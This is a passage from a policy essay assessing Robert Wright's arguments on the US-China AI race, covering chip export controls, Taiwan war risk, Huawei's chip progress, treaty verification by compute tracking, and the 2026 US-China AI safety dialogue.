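The second way Wright thinks the race could lead to war involves Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Wright argues that before the restrictions, a war that disabled TSMC's factories would have deprived China of chips it valued. Now the United States and its allies get those chips and China mostly does not, so China has less to lose from such a war. If the United States also seemed close to AGI, disabling the factories could become a goal in itself for China.

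Wright complained in March 2025 that the foreign policy establishment had failed to see this. Five months later, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), two specialists at Washington research centres, made much the same argument in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They explain that Taiwan's chip industry had seemed to give the island some protection, and that the controls may be undoing that protection.

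They confirm that the United States depends on Taiwan but do not expect this to last. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, though it still has to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of assembly. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. An attack would therefore damage American AI more now than later, which gives China a reason to act early.

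The claim that China has little left to lose is weaker. McGuire told Mallaby that the controls cover only certain types of chip, and acknowledged that Chinese companies can still train models on American cloud services and that smuggling continues. Chinese developers therefore still benefit from TSMC's factories and would suffer if a war destroyed those factories. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip gives China a further stake in their survival. The loopholes that hawks want to close thus preserve some of China's incentive to avoid a war.

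Destroying the factories would also leave the United States with the chips already in its data centres. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need about 25 years to match one year of Nvidia's production. If superintelligence were months away, an attack on TSMC would come too late to stop an American breakthrough, and data centres would be the more useful target. Attacking the factories makes more sense as a way to slow a longer race.

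Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also say that politics matters more to Beijing than chips. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, while the Taiwanese public increasingly rejects it. Xi Jinping has ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027. But China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about the army. Beijing may also think the excitement about AGI is overblown. The long peace has depended on the prospect of American intervention and China's hope of a political settlement, as well as on chips. Wright is probably right that the controls make war more likely, but they are one influence among several, and neither he nor these specialists estimate how much they add to the risk.

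### Whether the controls defeat themselves

Wright also thinks the controls fail to achieve their own aims. In January 2025, more than two years after the controls began, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. In *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China*, Wright (2025) took this as a sign of a fundamental flaw in the policy. He calls the policy self-defeating because he thinks the controls have not held Chinese AI back and have pushed China to build its own chip industry.

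Mallaby says Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones. McGuire replies that chip controls will hurt more as training requires more chips, and that Chinese companies all say they are short of computing power. Both can be right. The controls have not kept China far behind, but Chinese models might be even better without them.

There is good evidence for the push towards domestic chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, traces it to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist and many Chinese companies realised their supplies were at risk. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they cannot. The controls therefore bring Huawei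 customers. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the most important of these relationships. DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei needs a leading AI lab to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

That partnership is already producing results. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic, according to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026). With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (word fragments), the median wait for a reply to begin was 277 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that Huawei's chips can run an advanced model for the public, but not that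 they can train one, which is usually more demanding.

It also doesn't show that China has enough of them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate its power capacity, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it holds. They estimated that its computing power is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and the top of the range would be about an eighth. This compares single sites, not countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

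Other recent findings point both ways:

- **For Wright:** DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX beat the H200 on selected measures. The company ran the tests itself, and Nvidia has newer chips.
- **For Wright:** SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it gave them all of its advanced manufacturing capacity.
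- **For the controls:** Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both the performance of its chips and total output. A major reason is that China cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits.
- **For the controls:** CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.
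- **Mixed:** Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

The controls have given China a stronger motive to build its own chips while denying it the best tools to do so. So far the shortage of tools has mattered more, and "self-defeating" is too strong for a policy that still leaves China so short of computing power. Wright's claim could look better in the 2030s if China learns to make those tools itself.

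Wright's two complaints about the controls are also hard to reconcile. China has more reason to attack Taiwan or American data centres if the controls work and it falls behind than if they fail and it keeps up. Both complaints can be right only if the controls work for some years and then stop working. On Epoch AI's forecasts, the most dangerous years would then be those before 2030, when Amodei most wants to keep chips out of China.

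## Wright's proposals for cooperation with China and whether they could work

In June 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked Wright what he would do about China if he were president. Wright said Americans would first have to understand how China sees them. They would then stop trying to change other countries' governments, talk to China about AI, and deepen economic and scientific ties. His longer-term aim is a limited amount of global governance.

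### Cognitive empathy and the spiral of threat

Wright values cognitive empathy mainly because it helps a government predict how others will react. Americans describe their chip controls as a defense against what China might do with advanced AI. Wright says many people in China think the United States just wants to keep a rising power down. Chinese officials who believe this will act on it, even if American officials think it is wrong.

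Wright illustrated the gap with a story about a Boeing jet that China bought for its leader and found to be full of listening devices, even in the bedroom. He was not certain the story was true, but he said that everyone in China had heard it. Labenz had not, and Wright blamed the American media for that. The Financial Times and The Washington Post both reported the story in January 2002, but Americans seem to have forgotten it, which supports his larger point almost as well.

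Mutual fear can also intensify through what political scientists call the security dilemma. One country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees preparation for an attack and responds, and the first country treats the response as proof that it was right to worry. Wright says this contributed to the First World War.

Something similar happened over trade in 2025. In late September the US extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that many high-tech products need, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks both governments had suspended their measures. Empathy may have helped, but a hawk would say they backed down because each had shown it could hurt the other.

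### Leaving other governments alone

Wright thinks American efforts to improve other governments usually fail and often hurt the people they are supposed to help. His main example is Cuba, where decades of sanctions have impoverished the population without changing the regime. He wants a return to the spirit of the UN Charter, which restricts attacks across borders and largely leaves countries to govern themselves. He also thinks American lectures sound hypocritical. When Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, said Trump should have challenged Beijing about bullying its neighbours, Wright replied that the Chinese would have laughed, because the United States had just invaded Venezuela.

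Wright overstates the case when he says that sanctions don't work. In the standard study, the economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged about a third of them at least partly successful. But they also found that sanctions with modest aims succeeded more often than those meant to change a regime, which is closer to Wright's view.

Wright expects that ending the lectures would ease tension with China a fair amount. Burns's complaint suggests that Trump has already toned them down, but the two countries are still at odds over chips and Taiwan, and those disputes probably matter more than the lectures.

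### What China wants

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that conciliation calms a frightened rival but may encourage an ambitious one. The success of Wright's proposals therefore depends on whether China is acting out of fear or ambition.

Many hawks fear that China would use superintelligence to impose its system of government on the world. Wright told Rozenshtein that this was a "consistently unexamined assumption" in Washington, and that Americans may be projecting their own habits onto China. He imagined a Martian deciding which country should not dominate AI. The Martian might notice that China has not invaded or bombed another country since it attacked Vietnam in 1979. The United States has attacked another country at least once per president on average, even counting only attacks that the UN Security Council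 did not approve.

The American half of the comparison is accurate. The United States attacked Grenada, Panama, Serbia and Iraq under four different presidents. The Chinese half needs some correction. Chinese troops kept fighting on the Vietnamese border during the 1980s, and in 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in the Spratly Islands. In 2020 a brawl on the Indian border killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese ones. These clashes were far smaller than the invasion of Iraq, so the contrast between the two countries remains large.

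A better objection is that this record offers little evidence of what a much stronger China would do, because for most of the period China could not have fought a major war far from home. It also offers little evidence about Taiwan, which Beijing does not regard as another country. Amodei fears what the Communist Party would do with power that nobody could resist, and no country's past behaviour tests that.

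China specialists have examined the assumption, and they disagree. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in President Biden's White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading power and promote autocratic norms. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that China was making the world safer for autocracy, but mainly to protect the Party's rule at home, not to spread its system.

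Even if Weiss is right, hawks have reason to worry. After Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine, and its embassy circulated a list of 14 grievances that included hostile news coverage. A government can put pressure on free speech in a democracy without wanting to replace that country's political system. Wright makes a good case that China isn't trying to convert the world, but that doesn't show that a dominant China would leave other countries alone. He doesn't want China to dominate either, and told Rozenshtein he would prefer a rough balance.

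### Jeremie Harris and the case for a treaty

One hawk has reached a conclusion close to Wright's by a different route. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst who co-hosts the podcast *Last Week in AI*, said in July 2026 that a treaty with China would probably have to be on the table. Wright sets out Harris's reasoning in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*:

1. The Trump administration had just kept two powerful models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed their risks. Harris thought such caution was reasonable, because nobody knows how to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, and he was certain that China would do so.
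2. If such delays became routine, they would slow American AI, and China could use the time to race ahead, including in cyberweapons.
3. The United States can therefore afford to be careful only if something also holds China back. That could be an enforceable, verifiable treaty or a campaign to disrupt Chinese AI, which Harris calls "sub-threshold warfare".

Wright dislikes the second option, partly because such a conflict might escalate into open war. He welcomes Harris's support for a treaty, though Wright's own argument covers every danger that crosses borders.

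Wright and safety-minded hawks may differ more over how friendly the United States and China have to become. Some of these hawks point out that the United States made arms control agreements with the Soviet Union while the two were enemies. Wright accepts that such deals are possible but expects that a few of them will not be enough. He thinks that as AI advances, the United States and China will have to coordinate policy in increasing detail, which will require deep economic, cultural and scientific engagement.

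There is some historical evidence for both views. Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty weeks after mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing treats AI talks the same way, a narrow deal could collapse over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### Verifying limits on AI

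Wright told Rozenshtein that a country will need to know that others are not building certain kinds of AI, and that this will be harder than checking on nuclear arms. Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors can monitor the few plants that make bomb material. But the chips that train a dangerous model also do ordinary commercial work, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

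Chips are still the most promising thing to monitor, because training a leading model takes so many of them. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a training run at that threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

| H100s in use | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
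| 10,000 | About 290 days |
| 81,000 | About 36 days |

The last row is Cottier and Bye's central estimate for the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The range around it is wide because outsiders using satellite images can find a large data centre but can only roughly estimate its computing power. They also cannot see what it is computing.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to check this. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit thought some of this could be done with existing technology but other parts needed more research.

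The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Inspectors would have to track Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and the export controls are giving Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. China is also suspicious of monitoring built into American hardware, which is unsurprising after the bugged Boeing. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. A limit on training would also miss some dangers, such as the theft of an existing model, and it would have to tighten as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

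### Organic transparency

Because formal inspection will have gaps, Wright wants to supplement it with "organic transparency". When scientists collaborate and business people have drinks together, he says, each country learns more about what is going on in the other. He points to the Cold War, when Americans were fairly sure that neither Britain nor France was secretly planning anything deeply hostile, partly because so many people travelled and did business between those countries and the United States.

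Chinese developers already publish many of their models, and foreign engineers learned a good deal about how well Huawei's chips work from the code DeepSeek released for them. But friendly relations don't reliably expose secret projects. In the late 1950s Israel built a nuclear reactor at Dimona with French help, and the United States did not work out what it was until 1960. An AI project could be easier to hide, since it might look like any other work in a commercial data centre.

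Contact also gives spies more opportunities, which is one reason hawks want less of it. Organic transparency is probably more useful for judging a country's general intentions than for catching a violation. That could still help if each side's willingness to hold back depends on how likely it thinks the other is to do the same.

### Whether institutions could make cooperation hold

Rozenshtein compared the hawks who doubt that China will cooperate to the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War, who would gladly have eliminated the bomb but saw no way to do it. For him the question is whether any institution can sustain cooperation when each side has reason to cheat. Wright replied by describing the kind of governance he prefers and the change in thinking it would require, but he said little about what would happen to a country that broke an agreement.

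Inspection is part of the answer, and it does not have to be perfect. Let *v* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too. If *C* is the payoff from cheating undetected, *R* the payoff when both restrain and *D* the payoff when both race, cheating is worth (1 − *v*)*C* + *vD*. Restraint is better when:

*v* > (*C* − *R*) / (*C* − *D*)

The first two rows use the invented payoffs from the earlier discussion of the race, and the third covers a hypothetical case in which cheating brings a decisive lead.

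| Situation | *C* | *R* | *D* | Inspectors must catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk of disaster | 3.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 20% of cheats |
| 10% risk, with daily returns from AI of 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% of cheats |
| Cheating brings a decisive lead | 20 | 3 | 1 | 89% of cheats |

A treaty needs only fairly weak inspection if a secret lead is worth little. If a secret lead would let one country dominate the other, as Amodei fears, inspection has to be nearly perfect. So people who disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable may really be disagreeing about how much a country could gain by cheating.

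The nuclear record is better than the review in The New Republic suggests. It made the reviewer doubt that danger brings countries together. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. Fear contributed to this. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial test ban.

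But many of those gains have not lasted. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. No treaty limits China's arsenal, which has grown to more than 600 warheads. So shared danger can produce cooperation, but it may take a near-disaster first, and the cooperation may not survive a later change in relations. This history is discouraging for AI if the first AI disaster could be the worst one.

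### Global governance

Wright prefers the phrase "global governance" to "world government" because he wants to avoid concentrating power. A dictatorship that controlled the whole planet would have no outside competitors, and AI would make it especially dangerous. He would keep governance as decentralised and democratic as possible and give every country a continuing say. The United States and China could do a lot together before any global body was necessary.

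Wright also worries about concentrated power within countries. He thinks national governments need to regulate AI, but that a president with too much control over it would be dangerous. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a headlong race could cause enough disorder at home to allow an authoritarian takeover, the outcome the race is supposed to prevent.

Wright's proposals leave most of the practical questions open, including who would inspect, who would vote and what would happen to a country that refused to comply. The Finite Ape reviewer complains that "slow down and cooperate" is more or less the whole policy, and that the book never asks whether it could happen. The book's most practical example is how Kennedy and Khrushchev used cognitive empathy to end the Cuban Missile Crisis. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, found the advice underwhelming and wanted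 more detail about AI policy. But McCluskey was more sympathetic to the emphasis on psychology, and thought even small steps towards a global community could make agreements to slow AI more likely.

In his defence, Wright argues that detailed plans will fail while politicians and arms makers can so easily inflate the Chinese threat. He describes the political obstacle fairly, but a change in national psychology could take decades, and the people he is trying to persuade expect superintelligence much sooner. A modest agreement might also build trust, so governments need not wait for attitudes to change.

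### The US–China AI dialogue

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In July, Wright understood the talks to be narrowly focused on cybersecurity. He predicted that they would broaden if the two countries could avoid a crisis, which he called "a big if".

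The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

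The agenda has since widened, as Wright predicted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

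The incident channel addresses one of Wright's main fears, that a government will mistake an accident for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on each government trusting the other's explanation and on developers noticing an incident quickly, which OpenAI did not do in July.

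None of these agreements limits what either country can build. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Beijing's stated positions are closer than Washington's to Wright's. But China gives up little by taking them while the United States opposes global rules, and it could veto any enforcement by the Security Council.

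The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted American companies to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So far the dialogue looks more like the limited deals between rivals that some hawks favour than the broad rapprochement Wright wants. Neither country has yet had to give up anything valuable, so the talks have not shown whether either would keep a promise to do so.
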